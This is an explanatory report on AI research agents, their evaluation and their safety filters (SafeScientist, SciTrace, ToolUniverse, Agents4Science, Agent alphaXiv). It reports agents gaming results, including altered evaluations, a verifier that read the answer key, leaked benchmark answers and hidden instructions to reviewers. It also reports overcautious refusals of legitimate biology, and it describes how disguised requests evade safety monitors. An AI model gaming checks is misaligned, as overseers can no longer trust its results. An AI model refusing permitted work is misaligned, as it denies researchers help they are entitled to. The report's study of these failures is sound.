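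This modest link could arise because a strong model writes both a better program and a more convincing paper, or because the reviewer is impressed by a large reported gain. On one task, which was to improve a learned optimiser (a network that guides the training of other networks), there was little association. The paper with the highest review score on that task described an optimiser whose results stayed near chance on one of the data sets reserved for the final test.

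A single performance score can also mislead. The method in the top-rated paper on sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret the inner workings of language models, cut one error measure by 29% to 54%. But fitting took about 40 times longer, and results on a test related to interpretability got worse.

In a separate project, the pipeline developed an optimisation method. Lange and colleagues report that it matched or exceeded CMA-ES on five of seven robot-control tasks that were not used in the search. Judging by the published averages and standard errors, the method did clearly better on one task and worse on two, and the other four differences are small enough to be chance. The test is still useful evidence because the researchers ran it after the search, so the agents could not have tuned the method to it.

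### How much the surrounding software adds

Lange and colleagues say their ablations suggest that reliable research depends on the orchestration layer as well as the model. The 70 runs do not conflict with this, because they all used the same orchestration layer and so cannot show how much it contributes.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 runs, by model | The language model | Newer models tend to score higher |
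| 70 runs, by coding agent | The agent that edits and runs the code | Small differences, no consistent winner |
| Number of workers | One, two or four parallel searches | Two are faster than one; four bring no reliable gain |
| Shared notes | Whether workers see each other's conclusions | Faster progress; no significant difference in the final best score |
| Wording of the rubric | How clearly it bans a forbidden method | The loose version produced the wrong method |

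The tests of workers and shared notes, which used one task and three runs per version, suggest that orchestration mainly saves time. The rubric test suggests that it also helps ensure the program does what the user asked. None of these tests compares the system with a coding agent working alone on the same task, with the same budget and model, so the total contribution of The Agentic Scientist is unknown.

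Choi and colleagues compared AIM with ScientistOne, a pipeline with simpler rules for selecting ideas, on ten programming and model-development tasks. AIM scored 67.0% to ScientistOne's 65.4% on one group of tasks and 55.8% to 50.9% on the other. Both systems used the same component to write solutions, so AIM's gains probably come mostly from managing ideas better. But ScientistOne also has an orchestration layer, so the comparison does not measure how much either system adds to a bare agent.

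The figures from Ferreira and colleagues come closer to that. Replacing Qwen with Opus 4.6 in the simple loop improved the average score by 0.0044, while keeping Qwen and combining it with CMA-ES improved the score by 0.0051. On this task, better software around a weak model helped about as much as switching to a much stronger model. Both estimates are rough, and the combined method also searched a smaller set of options. The task also has a fast, exact score, and classical algorithms help most on tasks like that.

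For someone who already has a strong model, a published toolkit probably improves speed and record-keeping more than scientific ability, which limits its marginal risk. But the toolkit's output can improve whenever a developer releases a better model, even if the toolkit doesn't change, so an assessment made at release will go out of date. For honest users, the rubrics and audits may be more valuable than the rest of the toolkit, because a bare coding agent does not include them.

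### The ALIFE paper and its human editors

A development version of The Agentic Scientist helped produce a paper on Error Diffusion for ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The paper was openly a collaboration, and its human authors took responsibility for it, whereas nobody edited the workshop papers from version 2 of The AI Scientist.

Human researchers chose the research direction, the baseline, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. The system proposed and tested ways to extend Error Diffusion from two categories to ten. It reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour images. The researchers then applied the best program to robot-control and game tasks, for which they prepared the environments and added another rubric condition.

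Before submission, the researchers checked that the code tested the stated hypotheses and that the tables matched its output. They added statistical tests and corrected exaggerated claims. For example, the draft said the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, and they changed this to "performs on par". They also checked every reference, removed several that did not support the text and added important ones that were missing, including the original description of Error Diffusion. That description survives only on an archived web page, and a search ranked by citations would be unlikely to find it.

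These edits inserted 664 words (17.5% of the draft's length) and deleted 405 (10.7%). Word counts are a poor measure of an edit's importance, because changing a few words can reverse a conclusion. They also exclude the hours people spent checking code and references that turned out to be correct.

The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. The conference accepted the paper as a talk. One reviewer found the methods and results technically sound. Another liked the connection to neuroscience but wondered whether the paper belonged at a neural-network venue, and asked for clearer notation. The third was positive but wanted more intuition about how the method works and more detail on the baselines.

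The revision after review was larger than the one before it, with 1,329 words inserted and 630 deleted. Lange and colleagues describe these changes as clarifications that left the evidence intact. But they also added robot-control results that comply with Dale's principle, the rule that a neuron either excites or inhibits others, never both. Following that rule was central to the paper, and the addition suggests that at least some of the submitted results had broken it.

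The acceptance is evidence that researchers can use the system to produce publishable work, but it's unclear how much the system contributed, since nobody measured what the same people would have achieved with an ordinary coding agent.

### Two unpublished papers as a test

*Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), an independent study, removed most of the human help. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The submissions' authors then graded the results.

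The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

This design avoids two problems with other evaluations. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The graders also knew the questions better than most conference reviewers would, so the verdict depended less on who happened to review the work. However, people who have spent months on a question may judge an unfamiliar approach harshly, and two papers are a very small sample.

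The result fits the division of labour in the ALIFE project, where the system did most of the implementation, while people chose the question and decided which claims the evidence supported. Kirgis and colleagues did not test The Agentic Scientist, so the result does not show whether a more elaborate orchestration layer would have helped. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same unpublished question to a coding agent alone and to the full pipeline, with equal budgets and the same graders.

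### Safeguards and remaining limits

The Agentic Scientist runs its experiments in containers, a clear improvement on the weak isolation of version 1. The agents can still access the web, and Lange and colleagues repeatedly saw them use it to inform their ideas. The pipeline itself consults the literature only when it writes the paper, so an idea may go through the whole search before anyone discovers that it is old.

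The developers submitted only the Error Diffusion paper for outside review and kept the others for evaluation, partly to avoid burdening reviewers. The system watermarks its papers. The developers also call for sandboxes, records of where code and text came from, disclosure of what agents contributed, and a person accountable for the final claims. These safeguards do not include a filter for dangerous topics like the one in TinyScientist. All the evaluations concern machine learning, so they provide no evidence about laboratory work.

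Lange and colleagues acknowledge that checks are only as complete as their rubrics and evaluation programs, and they want a person to inspect even the results that pass. They suggest turning rubric conditions into automatic tests where possible and using reviewers from several model families, since a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. They also plan an interface that would let readers click on a claim to see the experiment behind it. This would make checking faster, but the altered mathematics evaluation would have been hard to catch this way because the reported accuracy matched the code's output.

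## Biology tools and screening for dangerous research: ToolUniverse, SafeScientist and SciTrace

Most of the evidence so far comes from machine learning. Biologists need other tools, such as gene and protein databases, models that predict how a molecule will behave in the body, and sometimes laboratory instruments. ToolUniverse, an open platform from Harvard Medical School, connects language models to such tools. Some of these tools could also help a person do dangerous research, and SafeScientist and SciTrace are two projects meant to prevent this.

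### How an agent finds and combines tools

ToolUniverse supplies tools to an agent that plans the work, such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI. It does not write papers. In *From Models to Scientists*, Gao, Zhu and Zitnik (2025) counted more than 600 tools in the library. By July 2026 it had over 2,700, according to a revised version of the paper *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

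Every tool comes with a plain-language description, a list of its inputs and outputs, and a standard call format. If a user asks for the sequence of p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer, the agent can get the chain of 393 amino acids with one call to a genetic database, without any information about how the database works.

An agent can't easily read 2,700 tool descriptions before each step, so it searches them with a component called Tool Finder. Its keyword search matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. Its embedding search turns the request and every description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the closest matches. A language model can also read a set of candidate descriptions and choose. This works better for vague requests, but the descriptions must fit into the model's input.

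Another component, Tool Caller, checks that the inputs have the right form and runs the tool. If the call fails, it returns an error message that helps the agent correct it. The agent can pass one tool's output to the next, send the same question to several databases at once, or choose each call after seeing the previous result. For common jobs, the platform has more than 130 ready-made workflows, called skills.

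ToolUniverse is very extensible because users can add tools without changing its core. They can write a description and a short function for a single tool, or enter the address of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server to add all of its tools. But a server from a stranger brings the weaknesses described in the TinyScientist section.

The uniform interface can also make control harder, because the same form of call can search a database or operate a laboratory instrument. A person who skims the log may not notice which calls had physical effects.

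### Three demonstrations and how far they were checked

In one demonstration, the developers asked Gemini CLI for a safer and more effective alternative to the cholesterol drug lovastatin. The agent searched the literature and identified the enzyme that lovastatin blocks. It then retrieved similar molecules from a public database and ranked dozens of them with models that predict how strongly a molecule binds and how the body handles it. The strong candidates included pravastatin, an existing drug with fewer unwanted effects. Another molecule was predicted to bind more strongly and enter the brain less, but a search showed that it was already patented for heart disease.

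Gao and colleagues count the rediscovery of pravastatin as confirmation of the workflow. It is weak evidence, because the language model's training data almost certainly included information about pravastatin. They report no laboratory test of the other molecule, so its advantages remain predictions.

A demonstration with published gene data allows a better check. The agent compared gene activity in airway cells from four donors, with and without a steroid drug, and found 4,028 genes whose activity differed. These included the gene the original study followed up and others known to respond to such steroids. A standard statistical program did the calculation, and anyone can repeat it with the same data.

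The hardest question concerned BLM, a gene that helps repair DNA. Losing its function makes cancer more likely, but blocking it might kill some tumours. The agent found data on 1,258 cancer cell lines, of which only 94 (7.5%) depended on the gene. It then examined a compound that blocks BLM. A prediction model gave the compound a liver-injury score of 0.99, where 1 is the highest risk, and gave five similar molecules almost the same score. The agent concluded that BLM was worth testing in a few types of tumour and that the compound was not ready for development as a drug.

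This is a suitably cautious answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shared chemical structure may cause the liver risk, but laboratory data would have to confirm this. The nearly identical scores could also mean that the prediction model cannot distinguish such similar molecules.

### What the tools add to a coding agent

The developers also measured how much ToolUniverse helps an agent that is already capable. They used 130 questions from the LAB-Bench collection, 60 that require biomedical databases and 70 about DNA and protein sequences.

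| Agent | Database questions, alone | Database questions, with ToolUniverse | Sequence questions, alone | Sequence questions, with ToolUniverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 56.7% | 78.3% | 94.3% | 99.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

The gain on database questions is substantial. With the tools, Claude Code answered 13 more of the 60 questions correctly. In the Codex test, only the agent with the tools was told to use them, so a small part of its gain may come from the prompt.

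With ToolUniverse, both agents also beat Biomni, a specialised biomedical agent with published scores of 74.4% and 81.9% on the same questions. But even without ToolUniverse, Codex beat both scores and Claude Code beat the one for sequences, so much of the lead probably comes from the language models.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused some of the questions on safety grounds, and the scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues do not report how many it refused. With the tools, Claude Code got 13 of the 60 database questions wrong, so it refused at most 13 of them. It got almost every sequence question right, so it refused hardly any of those. These were ordinary benchmark questions, so the refusals show that safety screening directly hindered legitimate biology.

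### Who approves a new tool

ToolUniverse can also write new tools. Given a plain-language request, its Tool Discoverer looks for similar code, writes a program, tests it and revises it until an automatic quality score reaches a target or it runs out of attempts. An expert must then review the tool before it joins the library.

The review depends on where a tool comes from. If a tool connects to an official database, the reviewer checks that it returns the same records as the source. If it runs a published method, the reviewer checks that it reproduces known results. For tools without such a reference, the reviewer fully examines sample inputs and outputs. These steps mainly protect users from wrong answers, and a tool that works correctly could still help with dangerous research.

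The review also covers only the shared library, so users can register any function on their own computers. Logging of tool calls is optional. The agent can get useful advice from a human expert through a tool, but this does not limit what the agent does, because it can choose not to call the tool. The developers recommend human oversight of consequential actions, which the surrounding program would have to provide.

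### Why harmless steps can form a harmful plan

Many questions in biology are dual-use. Knowing how a bacterium resists an antibiotic helps chemists design a better drug, but someone might misuse that knowledge to make an infection harder to treat.

A filter that examines one step at a time can miss danger that comes from combining steps. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside biology. An agent auditing an institution's data looks up the staff directory, matches the names to publications and then retrieves salary bands. Each request is routine, but together they produce a sensitive profile of every employee.

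Biological research has the same structure. Looking up a gene, comparing it with others and predicting the shape of a protein are everyday steps in drug development. Any danger comes from how the steps are combined and what the user intends to do with them, and neither is visible in a single tool call. Pipelines make the danger harder to notice because they often give the steps to different agents, whereas someone doing the work by hand would know what all the steps were for.

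### Safeguards before autonomy

Tang and colleagues argued in *Risks of AI Scientists*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, that developers of scientific agents should put safeguards ahead of autonomy. The developers of SafeScientist adopted four sources of risk from an earlier version of that work:

- The user openly asks for something harmful.
- The user hides a harmful aim behind academic or fictional language.
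- The user means no harm, but the work could have harmful consequences.
- The task looks neutral, but carrying it out is hazardous.

The last two sources are a good reason to worry about autonomy. An honest user may not recognise a hazard, and if an agent works for hours without supervision, nobody else has a chance to point it out.

Tests suggest that language models' built-in safeguards are not enough to prevent dangerous research. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 models in *ForesightSafety Bench* and found that nearly all did well on familiar dangers such as hate speech, but posed clearly higher risks in scientific research. Some also revealed specialised knowledge when the researchers disguised a harmful request as academic inquiry. The benchmark tested models alone, and a pipeline with its own checks might do better.

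The main objection to broad screening is that it also blocks legitimate biology. People who develop vaccines and treatments study the same organisms as people who want to misuse them, and use the same tools and vocabulary. The vaccine researcher mentioned in the TinyScientist section made this complaint, and Claude's refusals in the ToolUniverse test are a small, measured example of the problem.

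The disagreement is largely about accuracy. A filter that stopped dangerous projects and almost nothing else would satisfy most people on both sides. To judge a real filter, they would need to know how many dangerous projects it misses and how many harmless ones it stops.

### SafeScientist's four defences

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, put Tang's priority into practice. Their lead author, Kunlun Zhu, had also co-written the paper by Tang and colleagues. They built the system on TinyScientist and added a discussion between several expert agents, along with four defences:

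1. The prompt monitor reads the user's request. It combines Llama Guard, a model trained to detect dangerous text, with SafeChecker, which looks for known tricks for getting around safety rules. The system refuses a request if either one flags it. SafeChecker can also issue a warning for research that is risky but worthwhile.
2. The collaboration monitor is an extra agent that joins the discussion and objects when another agent steers it towards something harmful.
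3. The tool-use monitor compares each tool call with rules for safe operation.
4. The ethics reviewer checks the finished paper against the standards of leading conferences and revises it.

To test these defences, the team created SciSafetyBench, with 240 risky research tasks. The tasks cover six fields: physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, materials science and information science. Each field has ten tasks for each of the four risk sources. Language models proposed the tasks, and human experts checked that the facts were correct and the risks were real.

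SciSafetyBench also has 120 test cases for 30 simulated laboratory tools. Each tool is a function with settings such as temperature, and certain values or combinations count as hazardous. Researchers can test an agent this way without endangering anyone, but the simulation leaves out the sights, sounds and smells that would warn a person in a real laboratory.

### Where the safety score comes from

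The main comparison used 20 biology tasks from the benchmark. The pipelines only reviewed literature and wrote papers, because they could not run the experiments. GPT-4o rated the safety of each result, with 5 as the safest score. A refused task automatically received a 5, so the last column of the table gives an estimated average for only the papers each system wrote.

| System | Tasks refused | Reported safety score | Estimated score for papers written |
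|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, simplified version | 0% | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 | 2.0 |
| SafeScientist without prompt monitor | 0% | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist | 90% | 4.83 | 3.3 |

SafeScientist refused 18 of the 20 tasks. For the average to be 4.83, the other two must have scored about 3.3, the same as the papers from the version without the prompt monitor. The increase from 3.30 to 4.83 therefore comes from refusals. The improvement of about 35% that the developers report is the increase from 2.45 to 3.30, which the other defences achieved without refusing any tasks. That is arguably the more impressive result, since the user still gets a paper.

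Zhu and colleagues also state that safety did not reduce scientific quality. They excluded refused tasks from the quality scores, so for the full system this claim is based on two papers. The refusal rate matches TinyScientist's 18 in 20, but the two results are hardly independent because the teams, code and benchmark overlap.

The team also tested the prompt monitor on all 240 tasks, and it refused 208 (87%). When the team disguised the requests in seven ways, the refusal rate ranged from 54% to 100%. GPT-4o alone refused 65% of the undisguised requests and almost none under several of the disguises. The monitor is therefore a clear improvement, but it would not stop someone who kept trying different approaches.

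Results for the other defences were mixed. When a malicious instructor told the agent to use tools dangerously, the tool-use monitor raised the share of safe calls from 5.8% to 47.5%. With an honest user, the share rose only from 43.3% to 50.0%. Half of the calls were still unsafe without any malicious instruction, which suggests that GPT-4o did not know enough about laboratory equipment to operate it unsupervised.

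The ethics reviewer raised papers' ethics scores by an average of 44%. The team designed the scoring prompt along the same lines as the reviewer, which probably makes the gain look larger. Revising a paper does nothing about work the agents have already done. The collaboration monitor raised scores to about 4 when it took part in the final summary, but hardly raised them when it took part in the earlier discussion. The team calls these values placeholders in a caption in the preprint, so they deserve little weight. Zhu and colleagues later presented a peer-reviewed version at the EMNLP conference.

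### SciTrace: a shared risk record

SafeScientist's defences work separately. If the prompt monitor issues a warning but lets a project continue, the tool-use monitor does not receive that warning. SciTrace, published in June 2026 by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute, adds a shared record to the same pipeline.

At each of the four stages (planning, experiments, writing and review), the language model assesses the current work together with all earlier warnings and assigns one of five risk levels, from safe to blocked. The overall level is the highest so far, and certain combinations, such as dual-use biology with hazardous synthesis, raise it by one more level. A concern from the planning stage still counts when the agent later tries to use a tool or publish details.

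A second component examines every tool call before it runs, along with all earlier calls. The model judges whether the research request is harmful, whether this call and the earlier ones form a dangerous sequence, and whether the call itself is safe. A harmful request or a dangerous sequence adds 0.4 to a risk score, and the judgment of the call itself adds 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The program allows calls that score below 0.4, modifies those that score from 0.4 to 0.5, and blocks those that score higher.

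| | Call looks safe | Call looks uncertain | Call looks unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither request nor sequence looks harmful | 0: allow | 0.1: allow | 0.2: allow |
| One of them looks harmful | 0.4: change | 0.5: change | 0.6: block |
| Both look harmful | 0.8: block | 0.9: block | 1.0: block |

The top row shows that a call the model considers unsafe still goes ahead if the request and the sequence look innocent. This can happen when an honest scientist's agent picks a dangerous setting on a machine. SafeScientist's tool-use monitor was meant for such cases, but SciTrace uses it only as a fallback for errors. The risk assessment at the experiment stage might still catch the mistake, but only if the model notices the setting in the plan.

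When the program changes or blocks a call, another model call gives the reason and suggests a safer alternative, so the agent can often continue with the project.

### SciTrace's results

Swaminathan and colleagues tested SciTrace on SciSafetyBench with four language models. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that they also used for most of the detailed tests.

| Measure | Model without defences | SafeScientist | SciTrace |
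|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score (5 is safest) | 2.38 | 4.75 | 4.89 |
| Tasks refused | 0% | 87% | 93% |
| Safe tool calls | 40.2% | 78.1% | 92.5% |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.50 | 3.72 |
| Time per run | not given | 138 seconds | 189 seconds |

Most of the small rise in the safety score could again come from refusals, if a refused task also counts as a 5 here. Tool calls improved more, with the share of safe calls averaging 14.3 percentage points higher across the four models than with SafeScientist. The check on combinations explains most of this gain. Added to SafeScientist by itself, it raised the share by 11.6 points, compared with 1.1 points for the risk record.

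The team also looked for sequences in which SafeScientist had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. They found 80, and SciTrace changed or blocked at least one call in 63 of them (79%). This supports the argument that a filter should check the whole sequence. SciTrace did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. It missed the staff-profile example, among others, because its check was designed mainly around laboratory work. It is less clear how well the result would hold up against expert judgement, because GPT-4o decided which sequences were unsafe. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only 0.62 in physics and materials science.

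Some of the SciTrace paper's comparisons are hard to reconcile with SafeScientist's own paper. Zhu and colleagues reported that SafeScientist's prompt monitor refused 91% and 100% of requests under two kinds of disguise. For the same two, Swaminathan and colleagues report rates of 41% to 57% for SafeScientist and 69% to 81% for SciTrace. If the original figures are right, SciTrace has no advantage there. For safe tool calls, the SciTrace paper gives SafeScientist a higher rate than Zhu and colleagues did, 81% compared with at most 50% for the same model.

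The SciTrace paper also lists scores for The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory with Llama 3.1, supposedly from the full benchmark. All seven figures for each system exactly match those that Zhu and colleagues had published for 20 biology tasks with other models, so they are very unlikely to be new measurements. The comparison between SciTrace and SafeScientist may still be sound, but an independent team should repeat it.

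### The cost to honest researchers

SciTrace makes a run 37% to 44% longer, which in these tests added at most slightly over a minute. A bigger drawback is that filters block some legitimate work, and neither team measured how much. Every task in SciSafetyBench is risky by design, so the benchmark can't show how often a filter blocks harmless requests.

In half of the benchmark's categories, the user has no harmful aim. A typical sample of 20 biology tasks would therefore include about ten from well-meaning users, but SafeScientist accepted only two of the 20. This suggests that it rejected most of the tasks from well-meaning users. Some of these may have been too hazardous for any agent, but a human safety officer would often approve such a project with conditions, and the prompt monitor's warning category was intended for such cases.

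SciTrace's suggestions of safer alternatives come closer to what a safety officer does. Its developers report that direct refusals rose by only 5.9 points over SafeScientist, while safe redirections rose by 12.2 and safe completions by 19.2. These figures cannot be shares of the tasks in the main results, because SafeScientist refused 87% of those, leaving only 13% to redirect or complete. SciTrace's balance between refusing and helping is therefore unclear.

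A redirection can also spoil a study. In one example, the user wanted to know how a disease-causing bacterium resists antibiotics, to help design new treatments. SciTrace judged the request harmless and each tool safe, but the sequence of tools dangerous. The score was 0.4, the lowest at which SciTrace intervenes, so it told the agent to study a harmless organism instead. The resulting paper might look complete but answer a question about the wrong bacterium. A researcher would at least need clear notice of the change and a way to appeal to a person.

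Making the filter stricter or more lenient shifts this balance only a little. When the team raised the score threshold for blocking a call from 0.3 to 0.7, the refusal rate fell from 95.8% to 89.4% and the share of safe tool calls from 94.1% to 88.8%. No possible score lies between 0.6 and 0.7, so those two thresholds should have blocked the same calls, but their results differed by about two points. Differences of that size may be due to chance or to details of the software.

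As with TinyScientist, anyone who runs the code of either system can remove the checks.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Whether any of this affects the danger to the public depends partly on how much language models help untrained people. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to attempt a series of biological laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

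If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people and five. With such small numbers, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but this estimate was also uncertain. Even a modest advantage, if real, would matter because it could add up over a series of steps.

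The trial tested chat models from mid-2025 and did not test a research pipeline, so it may understate what current systems can do. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The mid-2025 trial also concerned hands-on work, whereas ToolUniverse mainly speeds up searching, calculation and planning. Most novices failed with or without a language model, which suggests that lack of practical skill was a serious obstacle that better planning software would not remove. Trained scientists already have that skill, and the trial provides no evidence about how much a pipeline would help them.

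## Agents4Science and Agent alphaXiv: what many users of pipelines produce

Most of the tests so far come from developers who ran their own systems or from small teams who ran someone else's. Two larger experiments collected papers from many users. Agents4Science was an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. Agent alphaXiv was a preprint server on which agents from 35 laboratories published their work between August and November 2026. The organisers of both made the papers and reviews public, so outsiders can see what many users of research agents produce.

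### A conference with machine authors and reviewers

Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI organised Agents4Science. Journals and conferences generally forbid AI co-authors, and researchers often hide how they use AI, so the organisers wanted a place to study this use openly. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection process.

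The conference received 315 submissions, and the organisers rejected 62 of them as incomplete. Three language models scored each of the remaining 253 papers from 1 to 6, using NeurIPS guidelines. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the machine reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

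| Reviewer | Average score | Average difference from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had refined on past conference papers until the scores were closer to those of human reviewers. The models still disagreed widely. Gemini's average score was above the pass mark, and it called one paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected missing experiments or cherry-picked results. The last column probably exaggerates Gemini's usual error, because a high Gemini score helped a paper get into the group that the experts read.

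The machine reviewers also found real faults. One flagged a paper whose text and table gave different values for the same statistic, and all three flagged a paper whose abstract contradicted its content. But no expert read the 174 papers below the pass mark, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected.

### How much people contributed

Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data, and writing. In 23.3% of submissions, AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage. Among accepted papers, the share was 14.9%. People tended to contribute more to the hypothesis and design and leave more of the analysis and writing to AI.

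Bianchi and colleagues conclude that accepted papers involved more human guidance, but the evidence is thin. The percentages imply that about seven accepted papers had almost no human contribution. At the rate among submissions there would have been 11, and a difference of four papers could easily be chance. AI did more than half of the work at every stage in nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). Submitting authors also reported these figures themselves, at a conference that rewarded a large AI contribution.

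Eight of the 48 papers accepted at Agents4Science (16.7%) used a specialised research agent. Most authors worked with general-purpose commercial models. This suggests that most of these papers would have existed even if nobody had released a research pipeline, which is relevant to the marginal risk of toolkits.

An accepted paper can also hide several failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports on four research ideas tried with six agents built using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three of the ideas failed during the experiments or their evaluation, and the fourth became a paper that Agents4Science accepted.

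### False references and correct but unimportant papers

The organisers ran a program that searched the web for every reference in every submission. It found a match for all the references in 111 papers, about 44% of the complete submissions. The other 142 had at least one reference that may not exist, though some of these could be false alarms because a web search can miss an obscure but genuine source. But the program did not check whether the works it found supported the sentences that cited them.

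A second program searched for hidden instructions to the machine reviewers and found them in two of the 253 papers, neither of which the organisers accepted. That rate is low, but authors knew that everything they submitted would become public.

Catching other errors took someone who knew the subject. One of the three prize-winning papers examined a San Francisco rule that waived towing fees for low-income people. According to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, the AI kept getting the rule's start date wrong, and a human co-author discovered this by checking the original source. A wrong date would be serious in a study that compares the periods before and after a change, and a reviewer who read only the paper would have had no reason to doubt it.

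Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney objected to the whole idea. He argued in a statement quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* that science is a collective human activity and that nobody should mistake the conference for scholarship. Better agents or better questions could address Wechsler's complaint about quality, but Ciriello's objection would stand even if every paper were correct.

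### From AgentRxiv to 35 laboratories

The papers at Agents4Science came from separate projects. In 2025, AgentRxiv gave agents a way to read and build on each other's work, as human scientists do. It is a preprint server where agent laboratories can upload their reports and retrieve those of others. In one test, agents looked for better ways to prompt a language model to solve mathematics problems. Agents with access to earlier reports raised the model's accuracy by 11.4% relative to the starting point, which would turn a score of 70% into about 78%. Agents that worked in isolation gained less.

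Agent alphaXiv repeated the idea on a much larger scale. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, the first author of the Agent Laboratory paper, led the project for alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing papers. They published the results in November 2026 as a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. It had not been peer reviewed when Blizovsky (2026) described it for an Israeli science site in *936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months*. Unless another source is named, the figures for the experiment come from *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* by the newsletter writer Andreas Maier (2026).

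The experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. Most studies trained or examined small open-weight language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

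### Public corrections and traceable numbers

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours. The agents also published many failures, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often.

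The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Other agents used the saved files to recalculate headline findings and reproduced every claim they tested. These steps address the mismatches between papers and results that Zhang and colleagues found in their pipeline.

A ledger can show that an agent copied a number correctly, but the number may still be misleading, as it was when coding agents in The Agentic Scientist altered their mathematics evaluation. Someone has to read the script or run a new test to find such a fault.

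### A journal with four-cent reviews

In the last week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, whose authors, editors and referees were agents. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in model fees, just under four cents each.

Its referees normally read only the text of a paper. In one test, they reviewed 16 drafts with a known flaw and 16 corrected versions. They identified the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones, because those versions openly discussed the limitation. The objection was therefore almost useless for telling which drafts were sound. The agent editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

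This kind of review also discourages honesty. If one agent tunes its classifier on the test images and doesn't report it, while another makes the same mistake, repeats the experiment with new images and explains what happened, a referee who objects to any mention of the problem will criticise the second paper and may accept the first.

The journal found more when its editor stopped relying on the text. The referees had to pause when the laboratory ran out of model credits, so the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a gap between code and claim in each of them:

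- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt contained the functions that the model was meant to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

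A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the studies.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The labels were somewhat informative, since major criticisms were more than twice as likely to overturn a conclusion. But half of the major criticisms did not overturn one, and an author or editor with only the reviews would not have known which half. The figures count criticisms, and several may concern the same study, so they do not mean that 77 studies were wrong. They suggest that a cheap text-only review works best as a list of things to test.

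### No significant effect is different from no effect

The agents were worst at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect.

The label-smoothing study shows why this is a mistake. Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and an agent trains five networks with smoothing and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average accuracy extends about 1.5 points on either side of the estimate. If smoothing really raised accuracy by one point, the experiment would usually fail to detect it. An agent that found no significant difference could conclude that a gain of several points is unlikely, but not that smoothing has no effect.

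A text-only reviewer could in principle catch this error, because the abstract contains both the result and the claim. The agents' journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Other mistakes were harder to see from the text, such as when agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

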